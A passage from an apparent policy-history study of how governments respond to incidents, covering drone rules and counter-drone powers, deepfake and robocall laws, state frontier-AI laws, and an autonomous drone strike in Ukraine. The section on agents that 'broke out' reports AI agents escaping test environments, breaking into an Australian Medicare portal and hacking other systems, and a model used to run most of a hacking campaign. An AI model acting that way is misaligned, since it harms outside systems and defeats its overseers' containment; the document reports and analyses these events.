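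CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule, and then a target of May 2026. A lapse in the department's funding delayed further meetings with industry until June. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10, more than five years after the pipeline shut down. Until the rule takes effect, water utilities, hospitals and most other private operators can choose whether to tell CISA about an attack.

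## 2015 to 2025: what earlier drone incidents changed

None of the five drone incidents in the table killed anyone, and in two of them nobody has proved that a hostile drone was present. New rules still followed each incident, although some were already being prepared.

| Incident | What followed | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 26, 2015: a drone crashes at the White House | Compulsory registration, December 14, 2015 | Over 10 months |
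| April 22, 2015: staff find a drone with radioactive sand on the Japanese prime minister's office | Flight limits, September 2015; no-fly zones around important buildings, March 2016 | Under 5 months; 11 months |
| August 4, 2018: drones explode near Venezuela's president in Caracas | American counter-drone powers, October 5, 2018 | 2 months, but the bill came first |
| December 19, 2018: drone sightings close Gatwick Airport near London | A wider exclusion zone, March 13, 2019; police powers, April 29, 2021 | 12 weeks; 28 months |
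| November 2024: people report drones over New Jersey | Counter-drone powers for state and local police, December 18, 2025 | 13 months |

### Tokyo and Washington

The drone in Tokyo carried a camera and a container of sand with traces of radioactive caesium. Yasuo Yamamoto, who opposed nuclear power, turned himself in and said he had flown it there on April 9, so it had sat on the roof for 13 days before anyone noticed. The radiation was too weak to hurt anyone.

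Japan's aviation law barely covered small drones, and flying one over the prime minister's office was not an offence. Prosecutors charged Yamamoto with obstructing the office's work, and he received a suspended sentence. In May the police arrested a 15-year-old boy who had hinted online that he would fly a drone over a Tokyo festival, which kept the subject in the news. The Diet amended the aviation law in September, and from December 10 pilots needed permission to fly near airports, over densely populated districts or above 150 metres.

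A separate law banned flights within about 300 metres of places such as the Diet, the prime minister's office and nuclear plants, and let the police disable drones that broke the ban. Members of the governing party introduced it in June 2015, but the Diet did not pass it until March 2016, two months before Japan hosted a G7 summit.

The flight in Washington was already illegal. The pilot, an off-duty employee of an intelligence agency, lost control of a consumer drone at about three in the morning and reported it himself. Prosecutors did not charge him. Two days after the crash, DJI, the Chinese company that made the drone, announced a software update to stop that model from flying within 25 kilometres of central Washington, though no regulator had ordered one.

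The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not require registration until December. Owners of all but the lightest drones had to pay $5 and mark each drone with a number. To explain the rule, the FAA pointed to a sharp rise in reports from airline pilots who had seen drones near their aircraft, and to the hundreds of thousands of drones that Americans were about to receive for Christmas, so the crash was probably not the main reason for it.

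Like ATF with bump stocks, the FAA had weak legal authority for its registration rule. A 2012 law barred it from issuing "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". John Taylor, a hobbyist, sued, and in May 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the rule for recreational drones. By then about 800,000 people had registered. But Congress restored registration in the defence bill that President Trump signed that December, and in 2018 it repealed the 2012 restriction. Registration was much easier to restore than the ban on bump stocks because it was cheap, it took nobody's property, and drone manufacturers supported it.

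Registration does little to stop a deliberate attack. A registration number helps only if the police recover the drone and the owner registered it honestly. The requirement to register does give prosecutors an extra charge. Jason Muzzicato, who used a drone to drop homemade bombs near his former girlfriend's house in Pennsylvania in 2019, admitted flying an unregistered aircraft, among other offences.

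### Caracas and the American counter-drone law

Two drones carrying explosives blew up in Caracas while President Nicolás Maduro was speaking at a military parade. Maduro was unhurt, but several soldiers were injured. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) links the attack to defectors from Venezuela's armed forces. Two months later, Trump signed a law that let the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security track, seize and destroy drones that threatened certain sites and events.

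The bill predates the attack, though the law's timing makes it look like a response. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2836* (2018) is dated May 14, 2018, 82 days before Caracas. Its sponsor, Senator Ron Johnson, held a hearing in June, where he complained about "reactive legislation in the wake of a terrorist attack", and his committee approved the bill about a week later. The committee's report on the bill, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Preventing Emerging Threats Act of 2018* (2018), came out a month after Caracas, but its case for the law rests on earlier events, including Islamic State's use of drones in Iraq, a 2011 plot to fly explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol, and a drone that dropped leaflets over two football stadiums in 2017.

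The bill addressed federal laws that could make it illegal for the government itself to stop a drone. Listening to the signals between a drone and its pilot could break the Wiretap Act of 1968. Taking over a drone's controls could break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law prosecutors had used against Robert Morris. And because a 2012 law had defined drones as aircraft, seizing one could count as air piracy. Congress had already exempted the Defense and Energy Departments from such laws for some purposes, and Johnson's bill copied that exemption for two more departments.

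So the measure was already drafted, and it had sponsors from both parties and, according to a White House statement, the administration's strong support. Defense Daily reported that Johnson first hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but it eventually passed as part of a law that renewed the FAA's programmes. The Caracas incident may have made some members of Congress more willing to vote for the measure, but it wasn't the source of the idea, the text or the bill that carried it.

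Johnson's committee had proposed that the powers expire after five years. Congress shortened this to four.

### Gatwick

Drone sightings near Gatwick's runway stopped flights for most of a day and a half just before Christmas and disrupted the journeys of about 140,000 people. The police arrested a local couple, released them without charge and later paid them compensation. No clear photograph of a drone emerged. The police closed the case in September 2019 without finding a culprit, and some people doubt that there was a drone.

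As with the Tylenol murders, the government could act without knowing who was responsible. Since July 2018 it had been illegal to fly a drone within one kilometre of an airport without permission, and that summer, before the sightings, the government had asked the public whether one kilometre was enough. On March 13, 2019, it extended the zone to about five kilometres, with extra strips beyond the ends of the runways.

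The wider zone would have done little to prevent what people thought had happened. Anyone who flew a drone over the runway in December 2018 was already breaking the law, and a five-kilometre limit is as easy to ignore as a one-kilometre limit. The change does help police somewhat, because they can now treat a drone three kilometres from an airport as suspicious without waiting for it to come closer. Within weeks, Gatwick itself spent several million pounds on equipment to detect and stop drones.

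The police waited longer for new powers. Ministers had promised a drone bill in 2017, but the government did not introduce one until January 2020, and it became law on April 29, 2021. The Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act lets officers order a pilot to land, search for drones in some circumstances and demand proof of registration. Most of these powers are useless until an officer has found the pilot, which the police at Gatwick never did. Paterson and Khalil still consider Britain's response perhaps the most proactive of any country's and attribute it largely to Gatwick.

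### Sunsets, sightings and a lapse

The American counter-drone powers of 2018 were due to expire in October 2022. Defense Daily's *Bill To Sustain Government Operations Extends DHS, DoJ Counter-Drone Authorities* describes a plan to extend them to that December through a temporary budget law. The U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* lists nine more extensions between December 2022 and March 2025, which lasted from five weeks to nine months.

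One of these deadlines fell on December 20, 2024, during the New Jersey sightings. Residents had been reporting strange lights and large drones at night since November, and the FBI received thousands of tips. KSL reported that federal agencies had concluded that many of the objects were ordinary aircraft and that they posed no danger. Some people were still worried, partly because officials couldn't explain every sighting.

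Supporters of a broader law saw an opportunity. Senator Gary Peters already had a bill that would let state and local police use drone-detection equipment and start a trial programme in which some of them could disable drones. A version had passed his committee unanimously in the previous Congress. On December 15 the Office of Rep. Andrew Garbarino (2024) published a letter asking House leaders to include a similar measure in the next budget law. Three days later Peters asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul objected, as he had with the chemical-plant programme in 2023.

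The Congressional Record prints their exchange in an entry titled *Social Security Fairness Act of 2023* (2024), after the unrelated bill the Senate was considering that day. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, conceded that the incidents might be "entirely benign", but argued that the public deserved answers and that federal agencies could not investigate every sighting alone. Paul replied that the government itself saw no threat, so no emergency justified skipping a proper debate. He warned that equipment for intercepting a drone's signals could also collect data from nearby phones, and compared the bill to the Patriot Act.

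Paul was right that the sightings were poor evidence for new powers to bring drones down, since many of the objects were aeroplanes. They were better evidence for the other half of the bill, on detection, because police with good equipment could have told residents much sooner what they were looking at. But Peters was asking for both halves at once. News 12's *Bill responding to drone sightings is blocked in the Senate* (2024) reported that Paul's objection meant Congress would do nothing more about the sightings that year.

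Two days later, Peters asked only to extend the existing federal powers, and Paul did not object. According to the Congressional Record's *Counter-UAS Authority Extension Act* (2024), the Senate agreed to extend them until September 30, 2025. A budget law signed the next day extended them only until March, and another in March extended them until September 30.

Congress then failed to pass a budget, and the federal counter-drone powers lapsed when the government shut down on October 1, 2025, although both parties supported them. *Counter-UAS Authority Expires Amid Government Shutdown* (Magill, 2025) quotes the Justice Department's assurance that it could still detect drones and prosecute their pilots. However, it had lost the authority to disable them. Garbarino, by then chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security, blamed the Democrats in a statement from the committee (2025). In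 late October, Bloomberg Government's *Shutdown Blocks Extension of Drone Fighting Authority* (2025) reported a separate bill to restore the powers for three years. Congress ended the shutdown on November 12 with a budget law that, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairman Garbarino Issues Statement on Vote to Reopen Government, Extend DHS Authorities* (2025), also extended the Department of Homeland Security's critical authorities.

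The chemical-plant programme never recovered from its lapse, while the counter-drone powers lapsed for about six weeks. Putting the extensions into budget laws exposed the powers to every budget fight, but it also made the extensions harder for a single senator to block. The powers also had more influential supporters. The FBI and the Secret Service used them, and the National Football League, which had counted more than 2,500 illegal drone flights around its stadiums in recent seasons, wanted Congress to expand them.

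### The law of December 2025

On December 18, 2025, a year after Paul's objection, Trump signed a defence bill containing the SAFER SKIES Act. The act extended the federal powers to September 2031. It went further than Peters's trial programme by letting any state or local police force or prison service disable threatening drones, if its officers have federal training and use approved equipment. These state and local powers expire at the end of 2031. Under the act, people who use a drone to commit a serious crime also face longer prison sentences.

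The New Jersey sightings do not seem to have been the main reason Congress acted. *Drones and National Security* (Wakefield, Inman and colleagues, 2026) credits a letter that more than 30 governors sent to congressional leaders in September 2025, which cited the use of drones in Ukraine. The National Governors Association's *Governors Applaud Congressional Action on Drone Threats* mentions drones near football games and plots against power stations in Pennsylvania and Tennessee. The administration stressed the major events the United States would host over the next three years, starting with the FIFA World Cup in June 2026. The World Cup gave Congress a deadline it could not move, as did the date on which the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect.

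The act gave the agencies 180 days to write regulations, and they published an interim rule on July 1, 2026, about two weeks late and three weeks into the World Cup. Like the FDA in 1982, they issued the rule first and took comments afterwards. An officer can qualify to detect drones through an online course, but must attend a two-week residential course to qualify to disable them. By July 1 the FBI's training centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). That is a small number for a country with about 18,000 police forces, though the FBI had given priority to the tournament's host cities.

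The act may prove weakest on jamming, because it exempts police from several criminal laws but not from section 333 of the Communications Act, which forbids anyone to interfere deliberately with licensed radio signals. On July 2, staff at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that police working under federal supervision could share the federal government's immunity, and gave them permission to use approved jammers for 180 days.

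Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) describes the objections of CTIA, the mobile-phone industry's trade association. CTIA argues that the FCC can't grant an exemption that Congress left out, and that the immunity covers only people acting as the federal government's agents, whereas the interim rule treats local police as acting independently. It also wants a monitored trial first, because a jammer aimed at a drone could cut off phone calls. The legal objection resembles the one that defeated ATF's ban on bump stocks. A court would no longer have to defer to the FCC's reading of the law, so Congress could avoid the dispute by adding the exemption itself.

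### Why the rules seldom cover software

After these five incidents, governments mostly restricted where people could fly, made owners register, and gave officials power to stop drones. None of the incidents led directly to a law on what a drone's software must or must not do, though governments have regulated drone software through other processes.

The main example is remote identification, in which a drone broadcasts its identity and position by radio, and usually its pilot's position. The American rule also requires that most new drones be unable to take off if the transmitter isn't working, so it regulates onboard software. Congress asked for standards in July 2016, and the FAA published its final rule in January 2021 and began full enforcement in March 2024. Japan has required remote identification since June 2022. In the United States, companies that wanted to fly drones over crowds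 had a reason to accept remote identification, because security agencies were unwilling to allow such flights until they could tell who was flying.

France came closer to regulating software in response to an incident. After unidentified drones flew over its nuclear plants in late 2014, it passed a law in October 2016 requiring heavier drones to carry electronic identification.

Geofencing, in which software keeps a drone out of forbidden areas, is mostly voluntary. The American rule requires identification, and the European Union's 2019 regulation requires many drones to warn the pilot about restricted airspace but does not require them to turn back. Paterson and Khalil overstate the rules when they write that Europe, Britain, America and Japan all require geofencing. The EU regulation does require a light drone that can automatically follow its owner to stay within 50 metres while doing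 so. European officials had drafted most of these requirements before Gatwick, as part of ordinary product-safety law.

DJI's history shows the weakness of relying on manufacturers. The company, which has about 70 percent of the world's consumer drone market, had extended its geofencing far beyond Washington. In November 2025, as Paterson and Khalil recount, it announced it would replace the hard limits with warnings everywhere. The following month the FCC moved to keep new DJI products off the American market because of concerns about Chinese technology, not because of what the software allowed pilots to do.

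Officials have practical reasons to prefer the other tools. An aviation regulator can enlarge the restricted zone around an airport and enforce it within weeks, on every drone already in use. A software requirement needs a technical standard, usually applies only to new models, and depends on manufacturers who are often in another country. Counter-drone powers are also unusually easy to support, because they benefit the agencies that ask for them and don't require drone companies to redesign anything. Privacy advocates and phone companies may object, but they have less at stake than a manufacturer whose product a law would change.

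Software limits work best against careless pilots, like the one who crashed at the White House, and they are a large part of the problem. If fewer of them stray into restricted airspace, the police can more safely assume that a drone there is hostile. Software limits may not stop the most dangerous people. Soldiers in Ukraine routinely alter consumer drones so that they no longer broadcast their position, and a person who builds a drone from parts can leave out the restrictions. But a determined attacker can ignore a no-fly zone even more easily.

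Experts disagree about which measures to add. In *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, Dass (2026) recommends tighter laws on buying and using drones, records that identify users, and better protection of likely targets. Paterson and Khalil want governments to agree on safety features that manufacturers must build in, as well as measures against 3D-printed parts.

The case for relying on police powers is weaker for drones that don't need a radio link to a pilot. Many of the devices police can now use work by detecting or disrupting that link. A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable doesn't have one, and a drone that can navigate and find its target by itself may not need one. Police can still try to spot these drones with radar or cameras and physically bring them down, but each system protects only a small area, and debris or a bomb may fall on people below.

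## 2024 to 2026: how governments responded to misuse of AI

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. The FCC responded with a ruling 18 days later. Governments took much longer to pass laws against sexual images made with AI, and they have adopted few rules in response to AI systems that break into computers. Three American states regulated the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, although no AI system had caused mass casualties.

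### A cloned voice in New Hampshire

The FCC applied an existing law to calls that use AI-cloned voices. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids most calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed to them. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) concluded that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking. Callers who use one must therefore get consent first and say who is responsible for the message.

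The calls probably hurried a decision that the FCC was about to make anyway. It had opened an inquiry in November 2023, in which it said that voice cloning appeared to fall under the 1991 act. On January 16, five days before the calls, 26 state attorneys general asked it to confirm this. A trade association for telephone companies also asked, and no commenter objected. The ruling also had a stronger legal basis than ATF's ban on bump stocks, because the FCC read the statute's words in their ordinary sense and reversed no earlier position.

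But the ruling added little to existing law, which already covered these calls. The message was a recording, so it counted as a "prerecorded voice" whether a person or a computer had produced it. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million under a different law, which forbids callers from faking their number to deceive people. WBUR (2024) reported that Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had first sought.

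Punishing Kramer was harder than writing the ruling. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that Kramer admitted arranging the calls, but a jury acquitted him of all 22 state charges. His lawyers had argued that the voter-suppression law didn't apply because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned the primary, and that the message never named Biden. Kramer also said he would not pay the FCC's fine. The League of Women Voters and individual voters sued him in federal court. According to the League, the court found that he had broken the 1991 act and three other laws, awarded damages to three voters and permanently barred him from similar calls. Kramer never appeared in that case, so the court did not hear his side.

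Kramer testified that he had paid a magician $150 to make the recording because he wanted to alert people to the dangers of unregulated AI. He faced decades in prison, which gave him a reason to describe his conduct as a public service. If he was telling the truth, he was a policy entrepreneur who created his own focusing event, but he got little of what he wanted at the federal level. Congress did not pass a bipartisan Senate bill against fake AI depictions of candidates, and the Federal Election Commission declined to write a new rule. The FCC published a further proposal in September 2024 that would make callers disclose their use of AI, but Ramer notes that after Donald Trump's election the agency showed signs of wanting to loosen regulation instead. Many states did pass laws on deepfakes in political campaigns.

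### From Taylor Swift to the Take It Down Act

In the same week as the robocall, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X (formerly Twitter). Travers and Saliba report in *Fake explicit Taylor Swift images* (2024) that one post drew more than 45 million views before X suspended the account. The White House said Congress should legislate.

Representative Joe Morelle had introduced a bill in May 2023 to make it a federal crime to share sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, according to PetaPixel's *Taylor Swift is the New Rallying Cry in the Fight Against Deepfakes* (2024). He renewed his campaign for it a week before the Swift images appeared, and his office hoped that the news would help. The bill stayed in committee and died at the end of that Congress.

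A different bill, the Take It Down Act, became law. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024, five months after the Swift images, but NNEDV's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law* points out that it borrowed heavily from the SHIELD Act, an earlier bill against sharing real intimate images. Campaigners also supported the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Combatting Image-Based Sexual Abuse (IBSA)* asked Congress to pass all three.

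The Senate passed the Take It Down Act in December 2024, too late for the House to act before its term ended. The Senate passed it again on February 13, 2025, and the House followed in April. President Trump signed the bill on May 19, almost 16 months after the Swift images spread.

It is hard to say how much Swift contributed to the law's passage. In remarks reprinted in the White House's *ICYMI* (2025), Cruz named four people when he thanked those whose advocacy had made the law possible, and Swift was not among them. Two of the four, Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani, were 14 when boys at their schools made fake nude images of them in the autumn of 2023. Swift brought the problem enormous publicity for a few days, while the two girls and their families kept lobbying for more than a year. Melania Trump, the first lady, also supported the bill, and very few members of Congress wanted to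 vote against it.

The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) describes the law's two parts. Anyone who knowingly publishes a real or fake intimate image of an adult without consent can go to prison for up to two years. The maximum is three years if the image shows a child. Since May 19, 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. The law puts no obligations on companies whose software makes the images.

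A court could decide that the act does not require platforms to remove deepfakes, because the criminal part refers separately to "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", while the part on removal mentions only the first. The opposite reading is at least as plausible, since the act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. Free-speech groups worried instead that platforms would remove lawful images to be safe. The act encourages this by protecting platforms that remove lawful images in good faith.

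### Grok and the European ban

Around the end of 2025, people began asking Grok, the chatbot built into X, to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 20,000 of children, according to Eunews. Politicians in Britain, the United States and the EU had responded by mid-January 2026.

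| Place | What existed before the scandal | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | A law of 2025 against creating such images, not yet in force | An order on January 15 brought it into force on February 6 |
| United States | The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate had passed in 2024 but the House had not | The Senate passed it again on January 13 |
| European Union | A bill to amend the AI Act, with no ban on such tools | Legislators added a ban, which has applied since December 2 |

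Britain acted fastest because Parliament had already passed a law making it a crime to create, or ask someone to create, an intimate image of an adult without consent. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) recalls complaints that ministers were slow to bring it into force. Once Grok was in the news, ministers needed only a short order, which the Ministry of Justice (2026) issued. The American bill was harder to enact. It passed the Senate unanimously but still needed to pass the House, as Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) reported.

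The EU's ban is more unusual, because it did not start from a finished draft. Fifty-seven members of the European Parliament from across the political spectrum asked the Commission on January 15 to ban "nudification" apps, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* reports that the lead negotiators had left such a ban out of their first draft of Parliament's position.

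The supporters did have a bill that was already under way. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed an "omnibus" to simplify the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and postpone some of its duties. Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, so legislators had a firm deadline. The AI Act also already listed prohibited practices and set penalties for them, so legislators could add the ban to that list. The Greens/EFA group, whose amendment put the ban into Parliament's version, regarded the rest of the bill as deregulation. Similarly, after the Equifax breach, American consumers had won free credit freezes through a law that loosened banking rules.

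Parliament adopted its position in March by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and reached a deal with national governments on May 7. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) records that the governments gave their final approval on June 29 and that both sides signed the text on July 8. The process took just under six months from the MEPs' appeal to the signing, which is fast for the EU.

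The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent. The European Parliament's *AI Act* explains that a company may still sell an image generator if it has adequate safeguards against such uses. The European ban applies to companies that supply the software and people who use it to make the images, while the Take It Down Act applies to people who publish the images and platforms that host them. A company that breaks the European ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

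Large AI companies had little reason to resist. Markéta Gregorová, one of the MEPs who negotiated the law, told Soares that most of them already blocked such images and would pay very little to comply (*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, 2026). Makers of nudification apps had the most to lose, but they could hardly lobby in public.

They are also the hardest to police. In June 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had named an authority to enforce the AI Act, and most of those authorities still needed a national law before they could use their powers. On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone. The ten sites had more than six million visits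 from the EU in October. Green MEPs commissioned the research to press for enforcement, and one day is too soon to judge a ban, but the sites' owners had known since July when it would take effect. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading. Working through these companies may be more effective than pursuing each site.

The EU may not have needed the ban to deal with Grok. The Commission said that Grok's behaviour was already illegal and opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in March that EU and British regulators were formally investigating X and its sister company xAI, which develops Grok. The ban matters more for apps that create images without publishing them, because a law on platforms is hard to apply to those apps.

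### Hacking with AI agents

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. In August 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model, Claude, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it reported a more serious case, in which a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets, and Claude had carried out most of the operation. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

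Anthropic closed the accounts and published its findings. Andrew Garbarino's homeland security committee asked the company to testify and held a hearing that December. The campaign did not give Congress an obvious law to pass. Hacking was already a crime, as it had been when Robert Morris released his worm, and American prosecutors can seldom reach hackers who work for another government. Anthropic also didn't name the victims, so the public had no pictures or people to remember. A law could make AI companies look for such misuse and report it, but Anthropic had just done both.

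The White House reacted more strongly to a model that nobody was known to have misused. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, and gave some companies early access so they could fix their products. Several of them warned that the model could endanger critical infrastructure. According to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), some officials then wanted a licensing system, and Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to Trump, proposed that developers prove a model safe before release, as drug companies must. After objections from figures close to Silicon Valley, the executive order in early June called only for developers to share models with the government voluntarily.

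Less than two weeks later, the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model, in response to a vulnerability that Anthropic said was common in models anyone could download. It lifted both restrictions at the end of June. Within a month, the government had moved from a voluntary scheme to a prohibition and back without any new statute. A president can drop an executive order as quickly as issue one, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe the legal authority for such a process as contested.

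They call Mythos a warning shot, meaning an alarming event that falls short of catastrophe but makes larger risks credible. They also think it was an easy case, because software companies could fix many of the flaws within weeks. Protection against an AI-designed pathogen would need vaccines, stockpiles and disease surveillance that take years to build, and nobody can recall a model that anyone can download. They therefore want the government to hire experts and develop tests before the next alarm, starting with voluntary reviews by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates models.

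Their most worrying point is that the next company to discover that its model can help make a biological weapon may hesitate to report it. Officials learned about Mythos because Anthropic disclosed it, and Anthropic then lost access to its market for some weeks. Investors such as Marc Andreessen dismiss most of these dangers as hypothetical, and critics of regulation within the administration have won many of the arguments so far. But even David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, conceded that the cyber risk from Mythos was more real than other risks.

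### Agents that broke out

In other incidents, no person had directed the AI system to attack anyone. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May and June. In June one agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare data, and the government did not hear about it until September. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Information Age reported in November that his government was planning tougher rules for AI.

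These cases fall between an accident and misuse. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the intrusions, so safety standards and inspection are more suitable remedies than they would be against a criminal. The incidents don't meet part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because the company learned of them before the public and officials did. A developer that can choose when to disclose an incident has some control over how much alarm it causes, and can wait until the immediate danger has passed and officials have less reason to hurry.

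The European Commission may respond first because it already has enforcement powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

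The Commission's investigation has not yet produced a finding, and the Commission may lack the legal authority to act, as ATF did. The AI Act exempts some research, and The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped. The counterargument is that a test stops being internal research once the agent enters somebody else's computer. If the lawyers are right, the EU would have to amend the act to cover such tests.

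### A duty to warn the police

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. Ten days later the public learned that OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of messages about gun violence. Employees had discussed telling the police, but the company decided the messages did not point to a credible and imminent attack.

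Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa and said afterwards that he was disappointed with what they offered. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wanted a national rule on when AI companies must alert the police. OpenAI loosened its criteria for contacting the police before any legislature acted, and said it would have reported the account under the new criteria.

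A legal duty would be harder to write than a company policy. Many people describe violence to a chatbot because they are angry or writing fiction, so a low threshold would send the police many harmless conversations and discourage people from seeking help. A high threshold might have missed this killer, as OpenAI's did. Legislators could model the duty on therapists' duty to protect people their patients threaten, which California's highest court established in 1976 and many other places have adopted in some form. But a therapist knows the patient and usually has to act only when there is an identifiable victim, while a company that scans millions of conversations doesn't know its users and may not be able to identify a victim.

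The case for some duty is still strong, because OpenAI had already judged the account dangerous enough to ban. A narrow rule could require companies to have trained staff review such bans and record why they did or did not call the police. A regulator could then check whether the company's judgment was reasonable, though the rule would not guarantee a warning.

### State laws without a catastrophe

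Without waiting for a mass-casualty event, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on severe risks from frontier models, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

| State | Signed | In force | Main requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California (SB 53) | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
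| New York (RAISE Act) | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | July 2026 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

California's SB 53 followed the failure of a stricter bill, SB 1047, which several large technology companies had opposed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked three academic and policy leaders for advice. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) endorsed no particular bill but recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting incidents. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, built much of this advice into SB 53.

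The experts also gave legislators a reason to act early. Bommasani and colleagues argued that good evidence includes simulations, technical tests and the history of other industries, as well as harm that has already happened. This is close to the opposite of legislating in response to a focusing event. Public alarm doesn't explain the law very well either. In a 2023 survey the experts cite, 48 percent of Californians were worried or pessimistic about generative AI, but 38 percent were optimistic or excited.

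SB 53 was easier to pass because the leading developers already published safety frameworks, and the law mostly required them to keep doing so and to follow those frameworks. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Democratic control of the legislature and the governor's office in all three states also helped, because it removed many of the veto points that stop bills in Congress. Congress had also left states free to regulate AI. In 2025, House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

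Later states could copy earlier laws, as New York did when its governor, Kathy Hochul, insisted on changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law. Companies had less reason to fight rules they already had to follow elsewhere. This resembles O'Donovan's finding that policy windows open as neighbouring jurisdictions gain experience. Illinois went further by requiring annual third-party audits, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls its law the first in any state to do so. The idea predated the Mythos announcement, since Bommasani and colleagues had noted in June 2025 that legislators in both New York and Illinois were considering such audits. But the Illinois governor signed the law three months after the announcement, so the alarm over Mythos may have helped.

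Legislating without a catastrophe meant accepting weaker rules. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and forbidden them to release one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's SB 53 contains neither rule. Developers must say how they handle severe risks and report serious incidents, but the state can't block a model's release for being too risky. Even these weaker laws are at risk, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

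## 2026: the autonomous drone strike in Zaporizhzhia and the response

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone flew into the city of Zaporizhzhia in south-eastern Ukraine, heading for a gas station. It failed to get around a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old university student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

Few people outside Ukraine noticed the strike, because such attacks were common. Jurist's *UN humanitarian chief warns increased drone use against civilians* (2026) gives a UN estimate that the war killed 437 civilians in Ukraine that month and injured 2,610, the highest monthly toll since May 2022. The strike became international news only on August 24, 49 days later. Andrew Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026) reported in the *New York Times* that nobody had been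 steering the drone and that an AI system had chosen its target.

### What people programmed and what the drone chose

People made most of the decisions. Operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station. Near the station, it used its camera to look for the kinds of objects its developers had trained it to recognise. It then selected its own point of impact, most likely the propane tanks, but never reached them. The three people died because the drone couldn't navigate around a building, not because it misidentified them as a target.

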